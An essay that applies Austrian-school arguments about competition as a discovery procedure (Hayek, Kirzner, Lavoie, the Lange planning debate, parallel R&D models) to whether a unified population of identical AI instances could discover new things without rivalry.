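# Whether a population of AI copies acting as one could discover new things without rivalry

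## The argument that competition creates knowledge

A central idea of the Austrian school of economics, which began in Vienna in the 1870s, is that competition creates knowledge. Friedrich Hayek did much to develop this idea. On this view, rival firms push each other's prices down, but they also try different things, some of which succeed, and so discover facts that nobody had before, including some that nobody knew were missing. A society that suppressed competition would then lose a way of finding things out, however able its planners were.

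Whoever holds an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run many copies of it. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own instructions and working memory. Suppose a company starts a million instances of one model, lets each read what the others have learned, and gives them all the single goal of finding a product, method or theory that nobody has thought of. No instance gains from another's failure, and none has its own money to bet on an idea that the others think is poor.

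A unified AI population consists of many instances with the same weights that pursue one goal and share what they learn. It contains no rivalry, if rivalry means that several parties pursue plans that cannot all succeed, and each is free to try without the others' permission. To find what rivals would have found, the population might need to reintroduce some rivalry through internal competition, deliberate diversity or simulated markets among the instances. Whether it would depends on what rivalry contributes, and the Austrian economists gave more than one account of that.

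### Scattered knowledge and new knowledge

Hayek made two claims about competition and knowledge, more than twenty years apart. The earlier claim, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), concerns knowledge that somebody already has. Hayek pointed out that if one mind had all the relevant data, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But no mind ever has all the data, which are scattered among millions of people as knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, which ship is about to sail half empty, or who has surplus stock when a delivery fails.

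Prices make this scattered knowledge usable. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of it is lost. A few people know of the change directly and act on it, the price rises, and users all over the world begin to economise on tin. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, and then to the substitutes for those. Almost everyone who adjusts their plans does so without knowing, or needing to know, the cause.

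Nobody in this story has to learn anything new to the world, since somebody knew about the mine or the new use from the start. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution, though it would have to attach an index number to each scarce resource to avoid working out the whole plan afresh at every small change. A unified AI population comes closer to this single mind than any planning office has. Its instances can observe local conditions directly and record them in full, whereas Hayek's planners had to rely on statistics that blur the differences between cases. A million instances will write more than any one of them can read, so they may well need summaries, or index numbers that work like prices, but one owner can supply those. Hayek's 1945 argument therefore gives little reason to think that the population needs rivals.

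*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. Hayek reasoned that nobody would hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if they knew the winner beforehand, and that the same applies to government contracts and to science. Competition is therefore worthwhile only where people lack the facts that will decide the outcome. The economic model of "perfect competition" instead assumes that everyone knows which goods exist, what they cost and who wants them, so it describes a state in which competition has already revealed these facts. For Hayek, competition even has to determine which things count as goods.

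It follows that the results of competition must be unpredictable and, on the whole, different from anything anyone could have aimed at. Competition must also disappoint people, because it does good partly by frustrating plans based on mistaken expectations.

Hayek then contrasted the market with the organisation. He reserved the word "economy" for an arrangement in which someone consciously uses means to serve a single ranking of ends. Such an economy has two limits. Only its managers' knowledge can affect what it does, and all its members must serve the same ends. The market order, which he called a catallaxy, can draw on every participant's knowledge and serves their many different ends. A unified AI population is an extreme case of an economy in Hayek's sense. The limit on knowledge may not apply to it, since every instance can contribute to the common memory and act on what it reads there,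 but the limit on ends applies in full.

The last step in the argument is that people must be free to experiment. Writing about poor countries, Hayek argued that habits change only when the few who are willing to experiment can make it necessary for others to imitate them. If the majority can stop those few, the discovery procedure fails. When it works, competition exerts "a kind of impersonal coercion" on everyone whose income depends on the market, and gets them to change in ways no command could.

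Hayek admitted that nobody can verify any of this "for those cases in which it is of interest". Only an observer who knew all the facts in advance could check how many of them competition had found, and the check would then have little point. Evidence can show only that societies which use competition find more than societies which do not, and Hayek thought that history showed this emphatically. Likewise, he thought, nobody can demonstrate scientifically that scientific method is the best one, and people accept it because it has given better results than the alternatives. But science seeks general regularities, whose value can be tested over a long time, while much of what a market finds concerns passing circumstances and soon loses its use.

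This admission rules out measuring what share of the discoverable facts a procedure has discovered, but researchers could still set two procedures to work on the same open problem and see which gets further. Hayek insisted on this kind of comparison. He granted that a market produces less than would be possible if all the knowledge that anyone possessed or could acquire were available to a computer at one central point. He thought it unfair to judge the market by that ideal, because no known method reaches it, and asked instead how the market compares with other methods that people could actually use. A unified AI population partly centralizes the knowledge that its instances already possess, but the dispute is over the knowledge that they "could acquire".

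### Search and discovery

Israel Kirzner, a student of Hayek's colleague Ludwig von Mises, explained what it means to acquire knowledge that nobody was looking for. In *How Markets Work*, Kirzner (1997) considered a good that sells at different prices in two parts of a market, with no transport cost between them. For example, it might sell for 8 in one town and 12 in another.

In one version of the story a trader in the cheaper town suspects a gap. She puts the chance that the other town pays 12 at one in four, and otherwise expects to find the same price as at home. She could sell 100 units there. The expected gain from finding out is

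0.25 × (12 − 8) × 100 = 100.

She should send someone to look if it costs 60, but not if it costs 150. In the second case the gap may last forever without her making a mistake, because the cost that deters her this year will deter her next year too. This is search, which means looking for something one already knows to be missing, at a cost one can weigh in advance, and standard economics handles it easily.

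In the other version, sellers accept 8 and buyers pay 12 because it has never occurred to either group that the other price exists. Both prices may be posted in the street, where comparing them would take no effort, but nobody compares them because nobody has a reason to estimate the chance of a gap they haven't thought of. Then a carter in town for a wedding reads both prices and notices the gap. He buys at 8 and sells at 12, which raises the lower price and reduces the higher one, and the gap closes as others copy him.

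Kirzner called what the carter did discovery, meaning that he learned something nobody had suspected and so nobody could have set out to find. Kirzner used the word "alertness" for noticing an opportunity of this kind, which had been in plain view. Kirzner (1997), in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, traces such opportunities to earlier errors by people in the market. Teraji (2021), in *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, distinguishes search from discovery by the kind of ignorance involved. People who search know that they lack information, whereas people who have overlooked an opportunity are unaware of it.

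A unified AI population should be very good at search. It can estimate the value of each line of inquiry, divide the work and avoid duplication. As computing gets cheaper, searches that were once too expensive become worthwhile. Discovery is harder to arrange, because an instruction to find something nobody has thought of doesn't specify where to look or the odds of success. Instances with the same weights and the same notes are also likely to notice the same things, so a million of them may all overlook the same discovery.

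However, the carter noticed the price while he was in town on other business, and a million instances working on different tasks have many similar chances to notice things. We would need experiments to find out how much their shared weights narrow what they notice, since Kirzner's theory includes no estimate.

Kirzner's carter can profit from other people's oversight without a rival. The American economist Don Lavoie thought rivalry was central. In *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), he argued that the knowledge a market relies on comes from the clash between people's plans. For example, two manufacturers bid against each other for the same steel because each has a different view of what customers will buy. The resulting price reflects both views, and neither manufacturer knew it beforehand. If this is right, a planner who abolishes the rivalry cannot then collect much of that knowledge,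 because it will no longer exist. Lavoie aimed the argument at socialists such as Oskar Lange, who had proposed a planning board that would imitate a market by following rules.

### Five jobs that rivalry does

Hayek, Kirzner and Lavoie thus credit rivalry with several effects at once. In a market these come together, but some other arrangement might supply one of them without the rest, so it helps to take them apart. Rivalry does five jobs:

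1. It produces varied attempts. People who know different things and want different things place different bets. Hayek held that each person's combination of skills is in many respects unique, and that its owner could not fully describe it to a government office. Variation, the differences among the attempts that a group makes at a problem, comes free of charge in a population of this kind.
2. It lets attempts go ahead without permission. An idea that nearly everyone thinks foolish needs only one backer. This is why Kirzner made unimpeded entry into markets the condition on which the whole process depends.
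3. It tests attempts from outside. A firm can admire its own product as much as it likes, but it cannot decide whether customers will buy. An outside test is a check whose result the group cannot set for itself. A purchase is one, and so is a laboratory experiment, or the verdict of a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.
4. It makes someone bear the loss. Boettke (2017), in *Israel M. Kirzner on Competitive Behavior, Industrial Structure*, describes profits as the lure in a market and losses as the discipline. If the person in charge of some resources fails to correct a mistake, somebody else will do it instead, and the resources change hands.
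5. It spreads what works. Firms that ignore a rival's improvement lose customers to it, so they copy it whether they like it or not.

The outside test and the loss together make up most of selection, the process that keeps some attempts and drops others.

A unified AI population starts out strong on some of these jobs and weak on others. It spreads results better than any market, because one instance can write down what it has learned and all the others can read it. This may even do harm, because if every instance adopts the first good result, their attempts grow alike and the population may stop trying alternatives that would have proved better. Permission depends on how the owner sets the population up, and the outside test depends largely on the task. Loss is the hardest job to reproduce, because an instance that wastes a week of computing loses nothing of its own. The same owner pays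 for the computing whether an instance was right or wrong.

### A strong reading and a weak one

The Austrian argument can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, discovery requires separate owners with separate aims, and no single owner can reproduce what they do. On the weak reading, discovery requires only many attempts and a fair test of them. Separate ownership would then be one way to get both, perhaps the only practical way in the economies Hayek knew.

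Hayek's contrast between an economy and a catallaxy supports the strong reading. When everyone serves one ranking of ends, nobody tries things that look useless by that ranking, including those that would have served an end nobody had thought to list. Mises gave a second reason. According to *Alertness, Action, and the Antecedents of Entrepreneurship* (Foss and Klein, 2010), he accepted that the directors of socialist enterprises might "play market" by making investment decisions as if they were competing for capital, but held that no one could ask them to "play speculation and investment". A speculator risks his own wealth, whereas directors who bid for capital that belongs to everyone are only following a procedure, so their figures do not reflect anyone's willingness to be ruined by a bad guess.

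Proponents of the weak reading can also cite Hayek. In the contests that open his lecture, an examining board sets the paper, a ministry awards the contract and a jury gives the prize for the poem. Each is a single body with a single purpose, and it uses competition to find out something it does not know. Kirzner leaves room for this reading too, since in his account a price gap closes because someone notices it, and a person can notice it without owning property. But the candidates and poets are different people, each with their own past and hopes. The contests therefore show that one owner can sponsor discovery, but not that a million copies of one poet would write poems different enough to make the contest worth holding.

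If a single owner arranges varied attempts, lets them run without approval and submits them to an outside test, the weak reading implies that the owner will find about as much as rivals would. The strong reading implies that the owner will still miss things without knowing it. This makes the strong reading hard to refute, because a success shows that one owner can discover something but is very little evidence of what that owner missed.

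### Objections and replies

Some economists doubt the argument on either reading. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, makes two complaints about Hayek's lecture. One is that it covers less than its title suggests. Hayek describes what Witt calls situational knowledge, meaning knowledge of which plans will work given what is currently scarce. New technologies and products are another kind of knowledge, and Hayek said outright that he would set aside the part competition plays in technical progress. Witt thinks competition through innovation may well be the more important feature of markets in the long run.

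This matters for AI because a population asked for a new product, method or theory is looking for the kind of knowledge that the lecture sets aside. The gap does not refute the Austrian case. Witt agrees that innovation competition greatly fosters economic growth, and Hayek's points about unpredictable results and about trying without permission seem to fit inventions at least as well as they fit the price of tin. But those points need a separate argument for inventions, because they don't follow from what Hayek showed about markets in existing goods.

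Witt also objects that innovation causes harm. Some people's skills or equipment lose value because of other people's inventions, and no insurer sells cover against inventions that do not yet exist. Innovation also does damage that nobody foresaw. Chlorofluorocarbon gas came onto the market as a cheap refrigerant, fire-extinguishing agent and hairspray propellant, and its part in depleting the ozone layer became clear only years after it had come into large-scale use. Governments cannot tax or prohibit in advance what they cannot predict, so the discovery procedure has ambiguous effects, and Witt thinks a defence of free markets that omits this is incomplete.

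Hayek partly answered the objection about losers. From the beginning, his account treated failed plans and the disappointment they bring as part of how competition works. This does not answer Witt's further point that voters have a sensible reason to want compensation when they cannot know whether the next invention will ruin them. As for the gas, a defender of competition can say that a single owner would have known just as little about the ozone layer. That seems right, because the damage came from the novelty of the substance rather than from rivalry.

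Even so, the example shows a limit of outside tests. Buyers judged the gas on price and how well it cooled, and their purchases did not reflect its effect on the stratosphere. An outside test can be fair and still measure the wrong thing, which is a particular problem for the weak reading because it relies so heavily on the test. A unified AI population that learned from sales would have made the same error. It might have made it faster, since it spreads new methods so well, but it could also withdraw them everywhere once a single instance had learned of the harm.

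Foss and Klein criticize Kirzner's concept of alertness. Kirzner has no theory of who will notice which opportunity, or why. They argue that discovery in his system is simply whatever causes markets to settle. They also find him inconsistent, because he declines to look into the causes of alertness, yet implies that it has some when he holds that taxes and regulation can switch it off by convincing people that the state will confiscate whatever they notice.

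Kirzner's reply, which Foss and Klein quote, is that he never meant to explain the secrets of successful entrepreneurs, only what happens in a market once somebody has noticed something. The reply is fair enough for that purpose, since the two prices in the example move together whatever the carter was thinking. But the question about AI copies depends on what makes someone notice. Because Kirzner's theory does not explain where alertness comes from, we cannot use it to conclude that machines lack alertness or that a thousand identical copies have more of it than one.

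Foss and Klein replace alertness with judgment, by which they mean committing resources when one cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Such judgment requires ownership. They draw on the economist Murray Rothbard, who objected that Kirzner's entrepreneur cannot suffer losses if he owns nothing, and asked in what sense he could then make profits. Even the carter has to pay for his 100 units before he can sell them. If the price in the second town has fallen to 7 by the time he arrives, he loses 100. Foss and Klein take from Mises the view that a market stays in order because people who repeatedly misjudge in this way run out of money and drop out.

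The strong reading gets its best support here, because the argument now depends more on losing money than on noticing things. A single owner can certainly withdraw computing from lines of work that fail, and so move resources as losses would. But the selection that Mises described takes capital away from people with poor judgment and leaves it with people whose judgment is better. Instances with the same weights differ in their instructions and in what they have read, but otherwise have the same judgment. Selection among them can pick out the better attempt, but is far less able to correct a fault in the judgment they share.

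A last dispute is over whether opportunities exist before anyone finds them. In the two-town example, the gap existed before the carter saw it. Joseph Schumpeter instead described the entrepreneur as an innovator who breaks up a settled state of affairs and creates a new one. Foss and Klein reject both accounts. They argue that under uncertainty, profit opportunities do not exist objectively, and that people imagine them, act on what they have imagined, and learn later whether they were right.

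Kirzner (1999), in *Creativity and/or Alertness*, conceded part of this. Within a single period, an entrepreneur can only notice facts that others have overlooked. Over a longer time, he may construct the future by his own actions, which requires boldness and imagination. Kirzner still maintained that the core of the role in both cases is seeing a gap between what inputs cost today and what the output will sell for later. This reply preserves the definition but weakens it, because in the longer case there may be no gap to see until somebody acts to create it.

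Whether opportunities are found or made probably depends on the kind of opportunity, and so do the prospects of a unified AI population. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone believes, and software can check it with little computation, so the population can try many approaches and keep those that pass without anyone risking a fortune. Demand for a new product, however, may depend on someone having already built it, advertised it and kept it on sale through a bad first year. Most of the money is therefore spent before the product is properly tested, and someone has to spend it on a forecast that others reject on the same evidence. Rival owners can disagree and each act on their own forecast. A million instances with one goal and one set of notes will tend to agree, so they will test only the forecast they favour unless their owner sets resources aside for attempts that most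 of them expect to fail.

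## Lange's planning board, which imitated a market by rule

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange worked out how a single owner might get the results of a market without rival owners. He was answering Mises, who had argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not tell which ways of making things were wasteful. In their foreword to Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), Peter Boettke and Virgil Storr illustrate Mises's point by comparing brick houses with platinum ones. Platinum might make the better house, but it is scarce and has more valuable uses, so in a market it is too expensive for builders to use. If the state owns every mine and brickworks, nobody trades platinum or brick, so neither has a price and the planners cannot compare their costs.

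Lange replied that planners need prices only in the broad sense of the terms on which somebody offers alternatives, not in the narrow sense of the rate at which owners exchange two goods (Cottrell and Cockshott 1993, *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*). A board can announce such terms even if it owns everything.

### The procedure at work

Lange's plan leaves people to decide what they buy and what work they do. For the means of production it runs in rounds:

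1. The board posts a price for every machine, material and other means of production.
2. Each manager treats those prices as fixed, picks the cheapest combination of inputs, and expands output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. The managers of whole industries use the same comparison to decide whether to build plants or close them.
4. The board raises the price of whatever is short, lowers the price of whatever is in surplus, and starts the next round.

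In a simple example, ten state mills make steel pipe for the building trade. In each mill, the first tonne of the week costs 1 to make, the second costs 2, and so on. A manager who follows the rule at a price of 10 therefore makes ten tonnes, and at a price of p the ten mills together supply 10p tonnes. The builders want 220 − 10p tonnes.

At a price of 10, the builders ask for 120 tonnes and the mills make 100, which leaves a shortage of 20. The board raises the price to 11. Now the builders ask for 110 tonnes and the mills make 110. If the board had started at 12, it would have seen a surplus of 20 and lowered the price to 11.

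The board needs neither formula, because it only has to see the shortage. That made the scheme a clever answer to Hayek, who had doubted that planners could collect the facts for thousands of equations and solve them in time. The board must still choose how much to change the price in response to a shortage. If it adds 0.05 for each tonne short, the price reaches 11 in one round. If it adds 0.1, the price alternates between 12 and 10 forever. Lange knew that such instability was possible but assumed that there would normally be a single stable equilibrium.

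Suppose there is a cheaper method that nobody has tried or suspects, such as welding the pipe from strip, which would cut the cost of every tonne by a sixth. At a price of 11, each mill spends 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 a week, so it would save 11, and the ten mills would save 110. At any price p, the mills would also make 12p tonnes instead of 10p, and the builders would end up with 120 tonnes at a price of 10.

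No step of the procedure introduces this method. The board looks for shortages and surpluses, and at a price of 11 it finds neither. The mill managers choose the cheapest combination of inputs among those they know. The managers of the industry see that the last tonne costs exactly what it sells for, so they don't build or close any mills. The builders get all the pipe they ask for. Nobody has a reason to change anything, so the price stays at 11.

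A mill manager with a vague idea of the method would not be much better off. To run a trial that cost 50, he would have to disobey his instructions and raise this week's costs for a gain he could not prove.

A market might miss the method too. But in a market, anyone who thinks of it can rent a shed, weld pipe and offer the pipe at 10.50 without asking the mills. The mills must then copy the method or lose customers.

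### Lavoie's rebuttal

Most economists after the war thought Lange had won the argument. Lavoie reopened it by claiming the two sides had argued about different questions. In his view, Mises had never denied that planners could cope in a world where nothing changed, and Lange had only shown how to reach equilibrium in such a world. Lavoie's chapter on Lange and the other market socialists is subtitled "rivalry ignored".

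Cottrell and Cockshott object that this underrates Lange, because his board does respond to change, and they are partly right. If the builders want 20 more tonnes at every price, a shortage appears and the board raises the price to 12. But the board can respond only to a change that somebody has already made and that causes a shortage or a surplus, so it cannot respond to a method that nobody has tried.

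Lavoie's central claim was that nobody could even set up the equations for a planned economy, however fast the computer. The facts the equations need come into being as people try things. For example, nobody could know that the mills would supply 12p tonnes by welding until somebody had welded pipe and counted the cost. Lavoie even criticised Hayek for bringing up the number of equations, because this suggested that better computers might solve the problem.

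He also thought that Lange had misunderstood what prices do. Lange wanted every manager to take prices as given. In a passage that Kirzner quotes in *The Economic Calculation Debate*, Lavoie instead described the entrepreneur as "the very causal force that moves prices in coordinating directions". The welder in the shed begins to change the price of 11 by offering 10.50. When everyone takes prices as given, only the board can change them, and it does so only in response to shortages and surpluses.

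Lavoie also objects to what happens in the rounds before the price is right. At a price of 10, the builders have asked for 20 tonnes of pipe that do not exist. In a market, the available pipe goes to whoever will pay most. Lange's scheme has no clear rule for sharing out the pipe, so some building sites stop work, and the plans of everyone relying on them fail too. Cottrell and Cockshott defend planning but accept this objection. They would have a computer work out a consistent plan before anyone acts on it.

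### What the Austrians learned from the debate

Kirzner sorts what economists understand about prices into three levels. First, a price makes people economise on what is scarce. Second, it passes on news, as in Hayek's example of tin. Third, it prompts people to discover things that nobody knew. Kirzner thinks Lange understood scarcity as well as Mises did, but went wrong because he left out discovery.

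But Kirzner admits that the Austrians had hardly mentioned discovery. A reader of Mises's 1920 paper could easily conclude that markets are useful because their prices stay close to the correct ones. As late as 1932, Mises wrote that the main schools of economics differed only in how they expressed the same basic idea. Lange and his allies then used standard price theory to defend socialism, which forced Mises and Hayek to work out where they disagreed with that theory. Lavoie held that the discovery argument was there from the start. Kirzner agrees that it was implicit, but this means Lange gave a reasonable answer to the argument as Mises had published it.

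According to Kirzner, even Hayek's 1945 paper did not clearly distinguish between the way correct prices let people fit their plans together and the way wrong prices give somebody a reason to look for what others have missed. Under Lange's rules, the only effect of a wrong price is that the board changes it.

If Kirzner's history is right, the debate was a small case of discovery, in which the Austrians learned what their own theory implied because able opponents contradicted them. Neither side had planned this. The debate needed people who sincerely disagreed, but nobody had money at stake. Cottrell and Cockshott remark that Mises and Hayek did not need the prospect of great wealth to put their best efforts into defending capitalism.

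### Computation, incentives and discovery

Lavoie returned to the subject in *Computation, Incentives, and Discovery* (1990), a paper on the cognitive function of markets. The title lists three problems that are easy to confuse. Computation means working out consistent prices and quantities from known facts. Incentives are managers' reasons to do this honestly and well. Discovery means finding facts that were not in the calculation. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, credits Lavoie's paper with helping introduce the argument that planning lacks entrepreneurs' innovation.

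If AI models replaced Lange's managers, worked very fast and did exactly what the board told them, the problem of computation would largely disappear. Cottrell and Cockshott showed in 1993 that it was already smaller than it looked. They wanted to plan with labour time as the unit of cost. The labour content of a good is the work done directly on it plus the labour content of everything used up in making it. If a tonne of pipe takes 2 hours of work and 1.1 tonnes of steel, and a tonne of steel contains 10 hours of labour, the pipe contains 2 + 1.1 × 10 = 13 hours. An economy has one such equation for each product, and each equation uses the labour content of other products.

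Cottrell and Cockshott calculated how long a mid-1980s computer that carried out 200 million instructions a second would have taken to solve the equations for the Soviet economy, which had an estimated 10 million products. The textbook method would have taken about 1.5 million years. A method that starts from a guess and improves it 20 times would have taken about three years. But most products directly use only perhaps a hundred others, so nearly all the entries in the table are zero, and a program that skips them would need about 17 minutes.

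This is a good answer to the objection that the calculations would take too long. It does not help with the untried way of making pipe, because the table records only current production methods. Fast managers would reach the price of 11 sooner and then stay there.

Obedient managers would also remove much of the incentive problem. A human manager may exaggerate costs to get an easier target, or hoard steel in case of a shortage. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, writes that delegating to a machine should not cause these problems, because machines are not opportunistic. That holds only if the machine does what its owner wants, which I have assumed here. Even then, an AI manager has no fortune to lose, so the selection by losses that Mises described is still missing.

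The discovery problem remains, and obedience may make it worse. A bored or vain human manager might experiment with welding despite the rules, but a perfectly obedient one never would. The fault lies in the rules, however, and a board that owned all the mills could still tell some of them to spend a tenth of their budget on untried methods. Lange's scheme therefore shows that a procedure for adjusting prices does not discover new methods, but it is weak evidence that a single owner cannot discover them.

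### Can planners pay for experiments?

Cottrell and Cockshott propose roughly such an instruction. They accept that technology and tastes change and that somebody has to experiment, but they call the idea that only capitalists can do so baseless. Their planned economy would set aside an agreed share of its labour time as an "innovation budget". Enterprises or groups of people with a new idea would apply for part of it. Two or more separate agencies would allocate it, so an applicant refused by one could try another.

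In their scheme, workers receive certificates for hours worked and spend them in shops, where a marketing authority adjusts the price of each good until the stock sells. A new product counts as a success if people will pay at least as many hours for it as it took to make. If a radio takes 20 hours of labour to make and sells out at a price of 25 hours, the planners make more. If nobody will pay 20 hours for it at any scale of production, they stop making it. Experts gain or lose influence depending on whether the projects they back succeed.

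This proposal comes much closer than Lange's board to what the weak reading requires. The applicants supply variation, and the shoppers supply an outside test that the planners cannot rig. The permission step is weaker, because every idea needs approval from one of a few agencies that answer to the same plan. The proposal is also only a sketch, so it shows how one owner might arrange for discovery but not how much that owner would discover.

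Other socialists accept still more of the Austrian case. Adaman and Devine's *The Economic Calculation Debate* (1996), which shares its main title with Kirzner's paper but draws lessons for socialists, builds on the modern Austrian account of discovery and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. It adds the economist Maurice Dobb's point that firms investing separately cannot be sure what the others are about to build. Two firms may each build a pipe mill when there is only enough demand for one. Adaman and Devine's *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* divides the debate into calculation, motivation and discovery, much as Lavoie did, and observes that the original participants focused mostly on calculation.

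Adaman and Devine's own proposal, participatory planning, keeps the buying and selling of what existing plants produce. The affected groups would negotiate decisions about new plants and closures, with a vote if they could not agree. Adaman and Devine think people would bring their tacit knowledge to these negotiations, so planning could lead to discoveries as well as coordination.

The proposal contains some variation, because pipe fitters, builders and neighbours of the mill have led different lives and will notice different things. The planners can draw on this variation, which a unified AI population lacks. Adaman and Devine also want the planning bodies to support a variety of innovations and judge them by several criteria.

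Hodgson (2004), in *The Limits to Participatory Planning*, doubts that enough of this variety would survive. He is sympathetic to a degree of participatory democracy, but notes that a new idea often begins with a few people who cannot persuade the rest. When engineers in Manchester built an early electronic computer in the 1940s, most experts thought one machine would be enough for the whole country. Hodgson sees no reason why a wider vote would have gone differently. Small improvements could also be held up, because it is unclear whether a workshop that replaces a worn-out lathe with a slightly better model has made an ordinary purchase or an investment that needs approval.

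A strange idea can be much more likely to get a trial if any one of several people can fund it than if a majority must approve it. Suppose that ten people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of liking the idea. If any one of them can pay for a trial, the chance that it goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With only two independent funders, as in Cottrell and Cockshott's minimum, the chance is 19%. If six of the ten must approve the trial, the chance is about 1 in 7,000.

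Discussion can change people's minds, as Adaman and Devine insist, so a real committee may do much better than this. Making approval easy also lets through many bad ideas, so it is worth doing only if a later test can weed them out using few resources. The 65% chance depends on the ten people judging independently. If ten instances of one AI model hold separate budgets but nearly always agree, the chance falls back towards 10%. An owner who wanted the benefit of ten funders would have to make the instances judge differently, which separate budgets alone would not do.

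Participatory planning has only a partial outside test. Customers can refuse to buy what existing plants make, and the planning bodies can see the sales figures. But sales figures provide little information about a plant that nobody has built. When planners choose among proposed or experimental products, they use criteria they have negotiated among themselves, so they partly determine the result. Hodgson adds that a company that centralises its decisions badly may lose out to competitors, but nothing comparable would correct a committee system that took on too much.

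Hodgson also objects that negotiation can never put tacit knowledge fully into words, since such knowledge is by definition hard to express. I think this weakens the proposal less than he suggests. A pipe fitter who cannot explain why a design is wrong can still vote against it. She is worse off when she has a good idea she cannot explain, because she needs to try it and can do so only after convincing the others.

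### The dispute renewed over AI

The philosopher Martinelli recently argued that no AI could make central planning work, because discovery needs a kind of agent that AI cannot be. He distinguishes agents that respond in a fixed way, such as a speed camera, from agents that adapt their means to a given goal, such as a chess program, and from "proactive" agents that set their own new goals. He says entrepreneurs have to be proactive and only individual humans are, because governments get their goals from their members and AI systems get theirs from developers, data or users.

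Martinelli's argument depends on the premise that an AI system cannot form its own goals, which he supports partly by assuming that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. His examples also weaken the distinction he draws between entrepreneurs and AI systems. He writes that an entrepreneur's general aim is profit and that she adopts new goals in pursuit of it. Someone who decides to import copper, for example, has to care about shipping in the Suez Canal. But an AI agent told to make a profit could adopt the same goals for the same reason. To exclude such an agent, Martinelli would have to show that discovery also requires choosing the final aim, and the copper example does not show that.

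Davidson relies on a different premise, that AI looks backwards. Lavoie made an early version of this argument in *National Economic Planning* (1985). Replying to the economist Wassily Leontief, who had written about smart machines, he said that a computer knows only what its programmer explicitly tells it. Davidson grants that language models do not need such explicit instructions, but maintains that they know only their data and, citing 2023 research, that they cannot generalise beyond it. He concludes that a machine trained on the past cannot replace entrepreneurs, because they look forward.

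AI systems have since found mathematical proofs that were not in anyone's data, which counts against this premise. But part of Davidson's case does not depend on it. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who says she doesn't know what she would pay for a can of sparkling water until she is standing in an airport or has just walked five miles in the sun. If people's preferences take shape only when they choose, a planner cannot know them in advance, however intelligent it is. It has to put the can on sale and see what people do. This argument supports an outside test, which one owner can run in many places at once.

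Davidson also borrows Rothbard's idea that a large company can plan internally only because markets outside it supply prices. Lange's board had no such markets for pipe mills or machine tools. A company that runs a million AI instances today does have them, so an argument against planning a whole economy may not apply to it.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies to several optimists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, who think that AI may capture tacit knowledge and so weaken the case for decentralisation. The essay rests on two premises. One is that some judgments can be made only by a person who is in the situation and has something to lose. Its example is a bank manager who senses that a borrower is in trouble from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time. Cosmos Institute concedes that people once said similar things about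 driving, and that cars now drive themselves, but argues that reading human intentions is different in kind. It offers little evidence for this beyond the example. A bank could test whether a model predicts bad loans as well as the manager does.

The essay's other premise, which Lavoie also argued, is that much market knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Akio Morita, a founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 although his colleagues objected and the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want it partly because it existed. I find this convincing as an argument against planning by calculation, since the demand for Walkmans did not yet exist in 1978 for anyone to measure. I find it less convincing as an argument for rival owners, because Morita worked inside one company, used its money, and overruled those who disagreed. The owner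 of an AI population could give a single instance the same authority, though that instance would first have to disagree with the others about the surveys.

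## Rival teams under a single owner

An owner who doubts that any one team will find the answer can pay several teams and see which succeeds. Governments and companies have often done this. Their experience shows how many of the five functions of rivalry a single owner can reproduce by making its own teams compete.

### When parallel research pays

In the 1950s the economist Richard Nelson worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and asked how many teams the Air Force should pay to work on the same problem. He built a mathematical model of the question in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and extended the analysis in a 1961 article. He concluded that parallel teams make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

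Suppose an owner can choose among several approaches, each with an independent 40% chance of working. The chance that three approaches all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance of at least one success is about 78%. The first approach adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 24, the third 14.4 and the fourth 8.6. If success is worth 100 and each approach costs 12, the owner should fund three, because a fourth would add 8.6 in expected value, which is less than its cost.

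The owner could instead try the three approaches one at a time and stop at the first success. This would keep the chance of success at 78% and cut the average cost from 36 to about 24, but the work might take three times as long. Parallel teams are therefore useful mainly because they can finish sooner.

Rival teams become much cheaper if the owner can drop the weaker ones early. Nelson's main advice was to run approaches in parallel during the first, inexpensive stages. Suppose a full attempt costs 12, of which 2 pays for a preliminary study that shows for certain whether the approach will work. The owner can then study six approaches and complete one that passes. This costs about 21.5 on average, less than three full attempts, and succeeds 95% of the time. Real studies are less conclusive, so an owner often has to keep doubtful approaches going for longer. Nelson adds in *The Economics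 of Parallel R and D Efforts* that it may even be worth developing several systems completely, testing them all, and giving the production contract to the best.

When every approach will work to some degree but a few will turn out far more valuable than the rest, the owner should run more trials the cheaper each one is, according to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011). This favours an owner of AI instances, who can start another trial at little cost.

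A single owner can even do better than rivals here, because rivals may duplicate too much. In the example, suppose eight firms each pay 12 to try a different approach, and those that succeed have an equal chance of winning the prize of 100. Each firm expects to receive about 12.3, so all eight have a reason to enter, but a ninth would expect a loss. Together they spend 96 for a 98% chance of success, leaving an expected net gain of about 2. The owner who stopped at three teams would have an expected net gain of 42. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches the same general conclusion with another simple probability model, in which some duplication is useful but too many firms enter.

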